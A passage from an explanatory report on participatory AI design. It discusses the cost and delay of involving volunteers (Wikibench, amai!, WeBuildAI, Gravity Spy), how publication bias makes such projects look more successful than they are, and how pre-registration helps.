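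In the studies that Todowede and colleagues reviewed, people with experience of mental health problems helped with data collection, analysis, design and leadership, but it was often unclear how the studies met the usual principles of citizen science. The reviewers did not rate the studies' quality because the documents were too varied. They recommend that projects report participation at each stage and evaluate the benefits to contributors. Without both, readers can't tell whether people who help lead a study gain more than those who only fill in a form.

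### Cost and delay

Projects rarely publish enough information to work out what participation cost, but Wikibench allows a partial estimate. Its twelve editors could earn $150 each, or $1,800 in total, and labelled 757 edits. That is at most $2.38 per edit, which seems cheap for labels that experienced editors had discussed, but it excludes the researchers' time and the cost of building the tool. Making the same payments for all of the roughly 330 wikis that engineers wanted to cover would cost almost $600,000. The newer model needed no new labels because it learned from past reverts.

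Most budgets leave out volunteers' time. The fifteen amai! jurors each spent two Saturdays, or 30 days of work in total, awarding one grant. A comparison that counts only the organisers' spending would miss that work.

Delay can be a bigger drawback than the time spent in the sessions themselves. The design work for WeBuildAI took a year, and Gravity Spy took six years to accept the Vibration category. Neither figure shows how much longer participation took than the alternative, because experts working alone also miss deadlines and put off acting on proposals.

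Whether the workshops are worth the time depends on how much the system is used. If they take 60 hours of staff time and the resulting wolf detector sends ten fewer false alerts a week, each of which would have taken up half an hour of a ranger's time, the detector saves as much time as the workshops took in 12 weeks. If the biologists planned to use the model for only a month, the workshops would take more time than they saved, though the volunteers might still value having a say.

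### Why published results favour success

Suppose 100 projects hold design workshops that have no effect on accuracy. By chance, 50 of the models perform slightly better than expected and 50 slightly worse. If researchers publish 80 per cent of the good results and 20 per cent of the bad ones, readers will see 40 successes and 10 failures. The workshops will seem to work four times out of five, even if every published result is reported accurately.

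Failures in participatory projects are especially likely to go unreported. The people who ran the workshops usually write the paper, and they may not want to embarrass a community group whose help they will need again. If a partner organisation drops out in the third month, there may be nothing to write about. A system can also fail after the paper appears, as happened when nonprofits stopped using algorithms built for them.

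Collecting more cases doesn't correct for failures that left no documents. Mushkani describes his atlas of 131 projects as a map of what is documented, and notes that a project is easier to find if it has communications staff or has to report to a funder. The atlas has an end date for only 29 of the projects. Some of the others are still running, but an abandoned project can look active if its web page is still online.

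Registering a study in advance makes it harder to leave failures unreported. Bohlen and colleagues had registered tests of both adjustable forecasts and explanatory charts, so they published the disappointing result for the charts along with the successful one for the forecasts. A participatory project could also register its study before its first workshop, and the volunteers could help decide what would count as failure.
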